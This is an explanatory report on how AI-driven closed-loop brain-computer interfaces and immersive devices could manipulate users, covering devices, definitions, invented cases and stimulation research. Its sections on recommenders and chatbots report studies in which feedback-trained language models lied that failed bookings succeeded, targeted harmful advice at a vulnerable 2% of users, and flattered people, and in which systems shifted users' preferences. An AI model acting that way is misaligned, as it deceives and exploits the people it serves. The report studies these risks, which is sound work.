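# AI-driven manipulation through brain-computer interfaces and the right to mental integrity

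## What is a brain-computer interface, and what would count as manipulation through one?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) links a person's brain activity to a computer. Most BCIs only read signals from the brain, but a few also stimulate it. Nearly all implanted BCIs serve people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor, type or produce synthetic speech. BCIs are one kind of neurotechnology, which includes any device or method that records or alters nervous system activity, from surgical implants to headbands for better sleep.

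AI has two functions in these devices. A trained model, the decoder, turns recorded brain signals into an estimate of a movement, a word, a percept or a mental state. If the device can also act on the brain, software can use that estimate to choose when to act and how strongly. The second function raises the question of manipulation, which is whether a system coupled this closely to someone could change what they perceive, feel, prefer or believe for another party's benefit. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), of Yale and Duke universities, warn of the possibility that the neural access a BCI needs to guide a robotic arm fluently could also be used to steer a user's choices, without the user noticing, toward outcomes that benefit third parties.

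### Reading, stimulating and closing the loop

Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, makes the best-known implant for reading brain activity. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman describes how surgeons place the implant in the skull, a robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the brain, and software translates the activity associated with intended movements into computer commands. The implant does not send signals into the brain or restore movement or sensation.

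Other implants stay outside the brain tissue. Tu's *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) sorts implants by whether their electrodes penetrate the cortex, lie on its surface or sit in a vein of the brain, and treats stimulation as an additional exposure with any of them. According to *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), penetrating electrodes pick up the firing of nearby cells and surface grids pick up the pooled activity of larger areas, while electrodes inside a vein spare the patient open surgery but get a weaker, less precise signal.

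The most common wearable device for reading brain activity is an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which picks up the brain's electrical signals through the scalp. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (July 2025) note that consumer EEG headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress or focus, and that muscle movement or outside noise easily disrupts them. Laboratory decoders can extract more, but they need a cooperative subject and cannot read arbitrary thoughts either. One that reconstructs language from functional MRI scans needs hours of recordings from the person and then produces a paraphrase of the intended words.

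Stimulating devices work in the other direction. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), the established implanted kind, electrodes deep in the brain deliver electrical pulses at settings a clinician chooses, most often to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Well over a hundred thousand people have had the operation. Other devices are worn, such as a headset that passes a weak current through the forehead, which Flow Neuroscience sells in Europe as a treatment for depression. All of these are forms of neuromodulation, a term that also covers the use of magnetism, ultrasound and carefully timed sounds or lights.

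A conventional stimulator keeps the same settings whatever the brain is doing. A closed-loop device measures the person's state, uses the measurement to choose an intervention, and measures again. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, the implant records a brain rhythm that rises and falls with the patient's symptoms, and software adjusts the current to match. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's version for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. Two sleep headbands, Elemind's and Earable Neuroscience's FRENZ Brainband, are closed-loop devices that require no surgery and deliver no current. They monitor EEG in real time and play sounds in response, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues count as two-way neural interfacing.

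Researchers who build speech BCIs use "closed loop" more loosely, to mean that the user sees or hears the decoder's output and adjusts to it. According to Khajehnejad and colleagues, changing the timing, accuracy or form of that feedback can change the user's neural activity, even when the task stays the same. A device that only reads neural activity still affects its user a little through this feedback, which the simple division between reading and stimulating leaves out.

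### What people have implanted, or can buy, in December 2026

Very few people have an implanted BCI. Will Biederman estimates the total at "around one hundred people" in a letter quoted in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). His company, Bridge Neurotech, is developing a competing wearable ultrasound reader that needs no surgery, so he has a reason to stress how small the number is, but the implant companies' own counts are also low. Neuralink reports more than 30 and its rival Synchron reports ten. Biederman's estimate excludes the much larger group with DBS.

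On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved LINK, its pivotal trial, a late-stage study that gathers the evidence needed to apply for marketing approval. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, may be eligible. Silverman cautions that the approval does not allow Neuralink to sell the implant, which remains investigational. A mirrored copy of Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists trials of device control and speech as active, and a trial of a visual prosthesis as upcoming. The prosthesis, whose only listed recipient so far is a blind cat, would take the company from reading brain activity to stimulating it, because a cortical implant of this kind produces vision by activating the brain's visual areas.

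Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube of electrodes. A doctor threads it through the jugular vein until it rests against the wall of a vein near the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. Four people received the first generation in an Australian study and six in an American one, and the longest-standing user has had it for more than five years. On 12 November 2026 the company paused enrolment in the trial of its second generation because of trouble with the lead, the internal wire that joins the electrodes to the implanted electronics. Synchron reports no safety hazard so far, and the FDA did not order the pause, according to *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) that relays reporting by WIRED. The trade publication Medical Tubing + Extrusion describes the earlier system as sensing but not stimulating. The second generation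 has fewer electrodes and a wireless link, and neither change would let it stimulate the brain.

Very few implants both stimulate the brain and let the patient control a computer. The German company Cortec fitted its Brain Interchange system in a patient recovering from a stroke, who received therapeutic stimulation from it and also used it to control a computer. In Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Cortec's chief executive says that, to the company's knowledge, no single implant had done both in one patient before.

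Merge Labs has attracted more money than most of these companies but has no product. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes it as a research lab with a long-term mission to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it and that it raised $252 million in seed funding. According to Constantin, the planned interface would use ultrasound.

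The wristband that Meta has sold with its display glasses since September 2025 picks up electrical activity from muscles in the forearm. The motor cortex drives those muscles, but the band records nothing from the brain, so it is not a brain interface, though it is often listed as one.

| Device | What it measures | Can it stimulate? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's implant | Neurons, through threads in the cortex | No, reads only | Over 30 trial participants; pivotal trial approved |
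| Synchron's Stentrode | Motor cortex, from inside a vein | No, reads only | Ten first-generation implants; second-generation enrolment paused |
| Paradromics' Connexus | Individual neurons, to decode intended speech | No, reads only | Early feasibility study |
| Cortec's Brain Interchange | Cortex | Yes, electrically | Both functions shown in one patient |
| Merge Labs' interface | Still in research | Still in research | No product |
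| Meta's wristband | Forearm muscles, not the brain | No, reads only | On sale |
| Elemind and FRENZ headbands | EEG during sleep | Yes, with sound | Consumer products |

A device that can only read brain signals may still influence its user. In 2024 Synchron added OpenAI's language models to its system, so that a patient could choose among suggested replies instead of spelling out each word with brain signals, 虎嗅网 reports. This helps people who find it hard to spell out every letter, but it also gives whoever decides which replies appear some influence over what the patient says. A similar problem can arise inside the decoder, where a language model's predictions about likely sentences may outweigh the evidence from the neurons.

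### Why immersive displays raise a similar worry

An immersive interface is a virtual- or augmented-reality device that controls much of what the user sees and hears. Like a television, it reaches the brain only through the eyes and ears, but it can also adapt to the user's reactions. Many headsets track head and eye movements. Software can use these movements to estimate what is holding the user's attention, then change the scene and measure the response. In full virtual reality, the display also replaces the user's view of the room, which leaves the user little to check the scene against.

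Synchron has already combined the two technologies. At a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2025, it showed Rodney Gorham, a Melbourne man with ALS, wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset and using his implant to control the lights, music, fan and robot vacuum cleaner in his home.

### Manipulation, persuasion, coercion and treatment

Changing someone's mind is not in itself wrong, so a definition of manipulation must exclude ordinary influence. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the philosophers Daniel Susser and Beate Roessler and the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as covertly shaping another person's decision by finding and exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. Persuasion openly gives someone reasons or incentives to weigh. Coercion is open too. A robber with a gun leaves the victim no acceptable option, but the victim understands the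 situation and hands over the wallet for a good reason. A manipulated person believes the decision was their own, although in the relevant respect it was not.

The device need not be secret. Someone who wears a headband every night knows that it plays sounds, but may not know that the sounds influence a decision or whose purpose they serve.

Manipulation may not have to be hidden. A guilt trip can move a person who sees exactly what is going on, and many people would still call it manipulative. Brain stimulation raises the same problem more clearly. Suppose a company tells a man that his implant will give him a craving at noon, and it does. Nothing is hidden from him, but nobody has given him a reason he could weigh and reject. A definition fit for neurotechnology therefore has to include both cases, so manipulation is defined here as influence that works by being hidden from, or bypassing,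 a person's capacity to judge and decide. This definition also drops the 2019 account's condition that the manipulator acts intentionally, because a learning system might adopt a manipulative tactic that raised its reward without anyone having planned it.

The wider definition seems to count medical treatment as manipulation. A stimulator that relieves depression bypasses the patient's deliberation for as long as it runs. It is treatment because the patient understood the kind of change on offer, agreed to it for their own benefit, and can withdraw. That consent covers only the change they agreed to. Consent is also central to the proposed right to mental integrity, a person's protected interest in not having their mind altered without consent. But it gives less certainty here than it does for a hip replacement, because a device that alters mood may also alter the patient's judgment about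 whether to keep it switched on.

### Four things a device might change

Claims that a device could "control minds" run together effects that differ greatly in difficulty. It helps to separate four targets.

Perception is what a person sees, hears or feels through the senses, and some neurotechnology is designed to change it. In July 2026, Science Corp gained clearance to sell a vision-restoring implant in Europe (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*), although that device sits in the eye, not the brain. Mood and motivation are how a person feels and how much effort they are ready to make, and DBS for depression aims to change both. A preference is a lasting ranking of one option above another, such as liking this coffee better than that one next week as well as today. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the coffee comes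 from Kenya, and unlike a mood it can be mistaken.

One kind of change can lead to another. Suppose a shopper buys an unfamiliar brand after a week of sleeping with a headband. She may have noticed the packet faster, been in a generous mood, come to like the brand, or come to think it better made. The purchase looks the same in every case, so researchers who record only what people choose cannot tell which target changed. Success with one target also does not imply success with the others. Making someone see a flash of light, for example, does not show that a device can change their opinions.

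### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented and do not describe any real product or company. They differ in how the device reaches the brain and what it targets.

A sleep headband monitors its wearer's EEG and plays soft tones that are supposed to deepen sleep. Its maker signs a contract with a drinks company, and the software starts mixing the drink's short jingle into the tones whenever it detects deep sleep. The wearer agreed to sounds at night but doesn't know about the contract. The jingle targets her preferences, because the drinks company wants her to choose its drink in the shop. Disclosure would remove the secrecy but not the whole problem, because she can't weigh an advertisement while asleep, even if she accepted it in principle the evening before.

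An implant successfully treats a man's severe depression with closed-loop stimulation. Its vendor also runs a paid wellness service. In a routine software update, the vendor retunes the implant so that he feels slightly more energy and pleasure while using the service and slightly less when he stops. He starts using the service more and puts this down to its quality. The update targets his mood and motivation. He consented to stimulation that would alter his mood, and the pulses may stay within the range his doctor approved, but he did not consent to stimulation meant to increase his use of the service.

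A virtual-reality headset takes its user through a shopping street and estimates his attention from his eye movements and an EEG sensor in the strap. The software uses these estimates to alter the scene to sell him things. If a jacket holds his gaze, the software shows it again on a passer-by, warms the light around it and fades a rival's shop window. It then measures his attention again and adjusts the scene. The changes act directly on his perception, but their purpose is to shape his preferences. This is the hardest of the cases to classify because physical shops also arrange light and goods to sell, and customers know that they do. The headset's user knows he is in a shop but does not know that the street is changing in response to his own glances.

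## How could an AI system come to manipulate the person it is connected to?

In the headband and implant cases, people at a company decided to exploit the user, but in the shopping street case perhaps nobody did. The designers may have asked only for higher sales, and the software may have found its tactics by trial and error. Any system that learns from people's reactions can find such tactics in the same way, provided they raise the number it is optimising.

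### The loop, step by step

A closed-loop system that learns repeats six steps. It records a signal, estimates the user's state, delivers a stimulus, measures the effect, scores that effect with a number called a reward, and uses the reward to update the rule by which it chooses stimuli. Engineers call that rule a policy, and improving a policy from rewards is called reinforcement learning. The algorithm does not require an explanation of why a stimulus works. It tries different stimuli and chooses more often the ones that earned high rewards.

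In *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS* (Humaidan, Xu et al., 2026), researchers at the University of Tübingen had an algorithm learn from people's responses when to stimulate their brains. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. A pulse over the hand area of the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch, and the size of the twitch depends partly on when the pulse arrives in the cycle of a local brain rhythm. An EEG cap recorded that rhythm in 25 healthy volunteers. The algorithm chose one of eight points in the cycle, a second device predicted when the rhythm would reach that point and triggered the pulses, and electrodes on the hand measured the twitch. In sessions meant to enlarge the twitches, the algorithm's reward was the current average twitch minus 1.5 times the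 volunteer's starting average. The algorithm had 400 trials to improve its choice, each lasting two to three seconds, for a total of 13 to 20 minutes.

After training, pulses at the learned point produced larger twitches than before, while pulses at random points did not. Sessions meant to shrink the twitches failed to bring them below their starting size, and half an hour later twitches had grown in both kinds of session. Results also varied widely between sessions with the same person. The loop therefore learned to push a muscle response in only one direction, and not very reliably. The study did not measure moods, preferences or beliefs.

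Other projects have worked on single steps. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, 2023) covers the policy. It describes software that was trained on past clinical data and then adjusted the stimulation of four patients during monthly clinic visits, to save energy without letting symptoms worsen. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) covers the update. It describes a controller that relies only on signals a device can measure inside a living patient, so that learning could continue after surgery.

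The stimulus can be an image or a task instead of a pulse. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a viewer's EEG determines which prompts a generative model uses to transform frames of a film. In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026) imagine a language model that would receive running estimates of a student's attention and simplify the task, or present it differently, when attention flagged. They warn that such a system could come to favour short-term engagement over the struggle that learning and therapy often require. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

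Even the reward can come from the brain. EEG shows a characteristic response when a person notices an error, and several groups have used this response to correct software that is learning a game or a robot task. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) takes a first step towards doing this with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood flow in the brain, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses fNIRS signals to train a robot's policy. These projects aim to make robots easier to teach. But the same technique would let a commercial system collect approval from a user who, unlike someone clicking a thumbs-up, has not decided to give it and would find it hard to withhold.

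### A decision process that includes the user

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a fixed reward function that scores what happens. Assuming a fixed reward function is reasonable for a warehouse robot, because nothing the robot does to the shelves changes what counts as a correct delivery. But a system that acts on a person can change the person who supplies the reward.

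In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this explicit by adding a variable to the model, θ (theta), for the user's cognitive state. It covers anything that affects how the user evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action now leads to both a new situation and a new θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score badly before the user changes and well afterwards.

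A recommender system that learns from clicks scores each moment by the user's state at that moment. Over ten sessions, and leaving the outside situation aside, it tries to maximise

R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θ₁₀, a₁₀),

where a₁ is the first action and θ₁ is the user's state when it happens. There are two ways to raise this total. The system can choose actions that suit the user as he is, or it can move θ to a value at which rewards come more easily. The formula treats minutes or clicks from either source alike.

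An influence incentive is the reward a system can gain by changing the user's evaluations. Carroll and colleagues say this incentive exists when every optimal policy makes those evaluations develop differently from how they would have if the system had never acted.

### Ten sessions with a headset

Suppose a virtual-reality headset plays evening scenes to help its wearer unwind. A sensor in the strap estimates how absorbed he is, and the software picks one of three settings for each session. The software's reward is the number of minutes he keeps the headset on.

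Setting A shows quiet landscapes, and he stays for 20 minutes every time. Setting B, which represents doing nothing, shows a plain grey room, and he leaves after 12 minutes. Setting C shows fast, loud scenes. He dislikes them at first and takes the headset off after 15 minutes, but after two sessions he has come to like them and stays for 30 minutes from then on. In the notation above, θ is his taste, which starts out calm and becomes restless under setting C.

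| Sessions counted | Total minutes with A | Total minutes with C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 90 |
| 10 | 200 | 270 |

A short-sighted learner, which counts only the current session, picks A every evening because A yields 20 minutes and C yields 15. A far-sighted learner, which counts all ten sessions, picks C because its total is 270 minutes, against 200 for A. The totals are equal after three sessions, and C's is higher from the fourth. Designers often make a learner count later rewards for less than earlier ones, but only a steep discount would protect the wearer from C. The learner picks C if each session counts for more than about 58% of the one before it, and values above 90% are common.

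The designers in this example set the software to increase minutes of use, and nobody asked it to manipulate anyone. It has no measure of taste, only records from many wearers in which long runs of C end with higher total minutes. The wearer knows that the scenes are loud, but he doesn't know that the software kept showing them through two bad evenings because people who sit through those evenings stay longer afterwards.

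Carroll and colleagues' own example has a larger initial loss. Bob starts out hostile to conspiracy theories and scores the first one his recommender shows him at −100. Seeing it converts him, and he scores each later one at +100, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step. They also prove a general result for simple cases in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot go back after changing. If the changed user yields a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one ever could, a learner that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to make the change. In the headset example, the averages are 30 minutes for the changed user and 20 for the unchanged one.

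Keeping the learner short-sighted solves the problem in setting C but not for clickbait, where the gain comes before the loss. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust next month, so a short-sighted recommender shows it and a far-sighted one has an incentive not to. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know in advance which kind of influence a product makes possible cannot choose a horizon that prevents both.

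### Why not reward what the user endorses?

The headset's maker could reward the system for what the wearer endorses on reflection instead of for minutes. Before the first session, the headset asks him what he wants, and he says he wants to unwind and go to bed, so a session of A scores +1 and a session of C scores −1. Ten sessions of A now total 10 and ten of C total −10, so the far-sighted learner also picks A and no longer has an incentive to change his taste.

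It is hard to know when to ask him. After ten sessions of C, he may sincerely reverse both scores because he now finds the landscapes dull. A company would normally measure endorsement with a satisfaction survey at the end of the trial, which would then reward the software for changing his tastes.

Relying on his first answer is not safe either. It would penalise a system for helping him acquire a taste he was glad to have. It can also lead to a bad result even when the system does what he first wanted, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates it, but his original wishes imply that the assistant should keep him writing poetry.

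They compare eight objectives, including ones based on the user's evaluations at the start, at the end, at each moment, and as they would have developed without the system. Each objective either permits influence that the user could reasonably object to or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. The most protective one allows a policy only if the user, in every state he might reach, would prefer it to the system not existing. This rules out setting C, because the calm wearer objects, but it would also rule out much teaching and therapy.

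These are toy examples with no human data. They assume that the designer knows exactly what the user would want in every state, which no real designer does. The problem arises even then, so better measurement alone would not remove it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, in ways most of us find acceptable, without first settling what would be best.

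User ratings show that approval can differ widely from endorsement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a sample of more than half a million conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words, often with signs of regret. Approval seems to drop when people notice that something has gone wrong, which a successfully manipulated person does not. The comparison is observational, so it can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

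### What has happened in recommenders and chatbots

The experiments on influence incentives tested software that shows people content or talks to them. Most used simulated people, and none involved a brain interface.

The clearest demonstration of far-sighted manipulation comes from a simulated recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a learner that planned ahead with one that maximised immediate engagement. The far-sighted learner achieved higher engagement (7.49 against 5.71), but its recommendations scored lower when judged by the preferences users had started with (−0.08 against 1.99). It had moved users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable, because predictable users were easier to engage. The researchers then added a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes,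 or from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The far-sighted learner's engagement fell to 5.28, and its score by original preferences rose to 6.21.

The team designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would improve the algorithm's performance. The result is good evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will exploit such an opportunity if it exists, but it provides little evidence of how often real audiences present one.

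Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and violence in therapy-like conversations if the user would approve. When a flight-booking tool failed, the model told customers that the booking had gone through. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward bad advice. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and gave them bad advice, while giving everyone else sensible answers.

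The attempted fixes were disappointing. Adding standard safety data to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the model's results on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful advice. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned instead to talk customers out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

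Most of this harm appeared when training optimised only one or two steps ahead. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour got little worse. Their experiment therefore supports one part of the concern, that software will learn to win immediate approval by whatever works on the person using it. The evidence for the slower process in the headset example, in which the software takes a loss today to make the user easier to please next week, comes from the simulated recommender and from theory. If long-horizon training improves, the chatbot experiment would be worth repeating.

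Deployed systems show milder versions of the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, describes the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw updates to its chatbot as a predictable result of training on short-term approval. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. They also tested a standard preference model, which scores replies during training, and found that choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change how often answers were disempowering. This is a better result than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but training with a preference model that is neutral towards such answers does not remove them.

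The incentive to manipulate carries over to a brain interface because it depends on the reward, not on the channel. Whether stimulation, sounds or scenes can change a person's preferences is a separate empirical question. If they can't, a learning system has nothing to exploit.

### What models of brain activity would add

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns general patterns from a large amount of data and then adapts to many tasks. Brain foundation models learn from recordings of brain activity. In a typical method, described by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the software hides part of a recording and trains the model to fill it in, so nobody has to label the data. One such model, BrainWave, learned from more than 40,000 hours of recordings. In March 2025, Synchron announced its own model, Chiral.

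These models could strengthen the loop in two places, the first of which is the decoder. A conventional decoder needs fresh training for each task and often for each person, while a foundation model might need only a short adjustment for a new wearer. Progress towards this is uneven. *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (2026), which covers work up to July 2025, found no robust model that could handle new tasks without further training. In the tests of *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), specialist models trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks. The largest comparison, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), tested 30 foundation models against 25 specialist ones on 57 tasks, and the foundation models did better on most of them. Larger models were not consistently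 better, but more training recordings helped. If that holds, a company that collects EEG from many thousands of headbands would have an advantage that better engineering alone could not match.

The second place manipulation could enter is the choice of stimulus. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model built at Meta that does the reverse of a decoder: it predicts the brain activity that a given video, sound or text will cause. The model was trained on functional MRI, and the full dataset for training and testing covers more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people. For people outside its training data, its predictions were closer to the group's average response than most individual members' own scans were. Adding an hour or less of recordings from one person improved its predictions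 for that person.

A policy with access to such a model could try thousands of scenes on a computer before showing anybody one. *NeuroVolve* (2025) describes such a search for still images. In new volunteers, its images aimed at the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in emotion, produced about the activity predicted. But these predictions cover only brain activity, so someone who wanted to sell jackets would still have to find out which pattern of activity, if any, precedes buying one.

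In their warning about steered choices, Bhattacharjee and colleagues go further and assume an AI agent that intervenes within milliseconds. The TMS experiment shows that such fast intervention is possible, but they are projecting that it could steer a decision. They want the law to impose on such systems a duty of loyalty like the one doctors owe patients.

The amount of data that learning requires is a practical obstacle. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025) raises the idea of rewarding software for a behavioural effect and letting it search for stimulation that produces one, and names the amount of data needed as a major concern. The Tübingen algorithm needed hundreds of trials to choose among eight options, even with a measurable twitch after every pulse. A change in preference would take days to appear, and the headset's wearer supplies only ten rewards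 in ten evenings. The software would therefore have to pool the records of many users. A popular headband could provide enough records, but an implant with a few dozen recipients could not.

### Four sources of manipulation

Manipulation through the loop can start with the vendor, with an intruder, with a state, or with nobody.

A vendor controls the loop from the start and can build the manipulation in, as in the examples of the drinks jingle and the retuned implant. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies comparable designs in chatbots, called dark patterns, which work against the user. These include outputs that keep people talking longer than they intended or steer them towards particular choices. Deliberate design usually leaves evidence, such as a contract, a product specification or a sales target.

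An intruder who gained access to the device or its data could change what the device delivers, falsify the signal it reads, or alter the reward so that the software learns to manipulate the user. Altering the reward may not require breaking in. Williams and colleagues point out that users of a chatbot can poison its training by deliberately rewarding harmful answers. In all these cases the vendor may also be a victim, and an investigator would look for changes that the vendor did not authorise.

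Unlike intruders, states have lawful powers. A government could order a vendor to hand over data or change a setting, forbid it to tell customers, or require people under its authority, such as soldiers or prisoners, to wear a device. Government influence is not always hidden or hostile. Carroll and colleagues mention the "nudge units" that some governments already run, and a public-health campaign that is open about its purpose is ordinary persuasion. But manipulation by a government is hard to guard against because the same government may also write the rules and supervise the regulator.

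In setting C, the manipulation comes from unintended learning, so there is no plan or break-in to find. The average over all users may also look healthy if the harm falls on a few, as in the 2% experiment. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model so that it appears only on a certain cue, although here there is no attacker. Finding it requires checking what happens to particular users over time, and usually only the company that runs the training has the records to do so. If the headset's maker sees what setting C does to its customers and keeps it for the extra minutes, it is manipulating them deliberately from then on.

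## Can electrical or ultrasonic stimulation change what people perceive, feel or choose?

Stimulation can change what a person perceives and how they feel, at least when the electrodes are inside the skull. The evidence that it can change what they choose is much weaker. Surgeons do not open a healthy person's skull for an experiment, so nearly all the human results come from people with epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or severe depression, and most of the groups are small. The better studies compare real stimulation with a sham, in which the equipment is in place but delivers no effective dose.

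### Perception

The clearest demonstration comes from experiments on monkeys more than thirty years ago. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated area MT, a part of the visual cortex in which neighbouring neurons respond to the same direction of motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes how three rhesus monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots, only some of which moved together, and earned a drink by looking towards the light that matched the direction of movement. On a random half of the trials, a microelectrode passed a 10-microamp current into a cluster of neurons that responded most strongly to one of the two possible directions.

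The current biased the monkeys towards reporting the direction those neurons preferred. The bias was statistically significant at 30 of the 62 sites tested, and at 29 of those 30 it was towards the preferred direction. In one session the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move together, and in another, 20.1%. The effect shrank or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered, so the current was probably altering the visual signal and not just pushing the eyes to one side. In later experiments, the monkeys' confidence shifted along with their choices, as it would if the dots' motion had changed.

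The method depends on precise current and electrode placement. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reports that raising the current to 80 microamps removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task, and that moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre also abolished the effect. Other teams have used the same approach to bias animals' judgements of depth and of the direction they seemed to be heading. Stimulating sites that respond to faces made monkeys more likely to classify an unclear picture as a face.

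In 2012, doctors at Stanford University stimulated the brain of a 45-year-old man through electrodes placed on its surface to find the source of his epileptic seizures. Two of the electrodes lay over parts of the right fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. In seven trials, about a second of current through these electrodes distorted the faces of people in the room. "You just turned into somebody else," he told the examiner, whose features he said had drooped. He explained afterwards that the face had looked distorted, not like another person's intact face. Faces did not change in four sham trials or in three trials through nearby electrodes. A television and the writing on a balloon looked slightly different under stimulation, but he could not say how.

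Other evidence supports this result only in part. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex* covers stimulation at 52 sites in the same region, 24 of which were face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only during real, not sham, stimulation, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call these bedside reports anecdotal.

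Electrical stimulation can distort what people see more easily than it can create an image. Cicmil and Krug describe how current applied to the primary visual cortex makes people see phosphenes, small spots of light that one patient compared to a star in the sky. The same current often has no perceptible effect further along the visual pathway, although a few patients have reported faces or remembered scenes. The effect may often be absent because these later areas rely on patterns of activity spread over more tissue, which a single electrode cannot reproduce.

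Visual prostheses therefore build images out of spots of light. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex* (Fernández et al., 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who had 96 electrodes implanted for six months and could recognise some letters and the edges of objects. *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision in Sighted and Blind Humans* (Beauchamp et al., 2020) reports that when electrodes were stimulated in sequence, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm, one blind participant identified up to 86 shapes a minute. The best clinical results come from Science Corp's retinal implant, which was cleared for sale in Europe in 2026. After a year, 26 of 32 patients had a meaningful improvement in reading an eye chart (Holz et al., 2025, *New England Journal of Medicine*). None of these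 devices can yet show a blind person a convincing room or make a sighted person see a convincing object that isn't there.

### The urge to move

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) came closest to implanting a wish. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* reports that they stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during brain surgery to remove tumours. Current applied to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move a hand, a foot or their lips, though they did not move. One patient, quoted in Scientific American's *The Will to Power*, reported "a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth". At higher currents, patients became convinced that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

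Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) describes one patient who flexed his wrist, fingers and elbow but told the surgeons he had felt nothing. Yong also contrasts Desmurget's parietal patients with those in a 1991 study by Itzhak Fried, who stimulated a third region, the supplementary motor area. Fried's patients felt an urge that seemed to come from outside their own will, whereas Desmurget's used words such as "will" and "wanting to" without prompting.

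This matters for manipulation because a desire that feels like one's own gives no warning of its source. But the evidence is slight. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that only four patients had parietal stimulation, one of whom had a tumour close to the site that may have reorganised the surrounding cortex. In the experiment it describes, magnetic pulses over a nearby parietal area produced no sense of movement. The pulses lasted half a second instead of four seconds and mostly reached a different spot, so this is not a failed replication. The desires patients reported were also simple, such as wanting to lick their lips. Nobody has used an electrode to produce a desire as specific as wanting a particular jacket.

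### Mood

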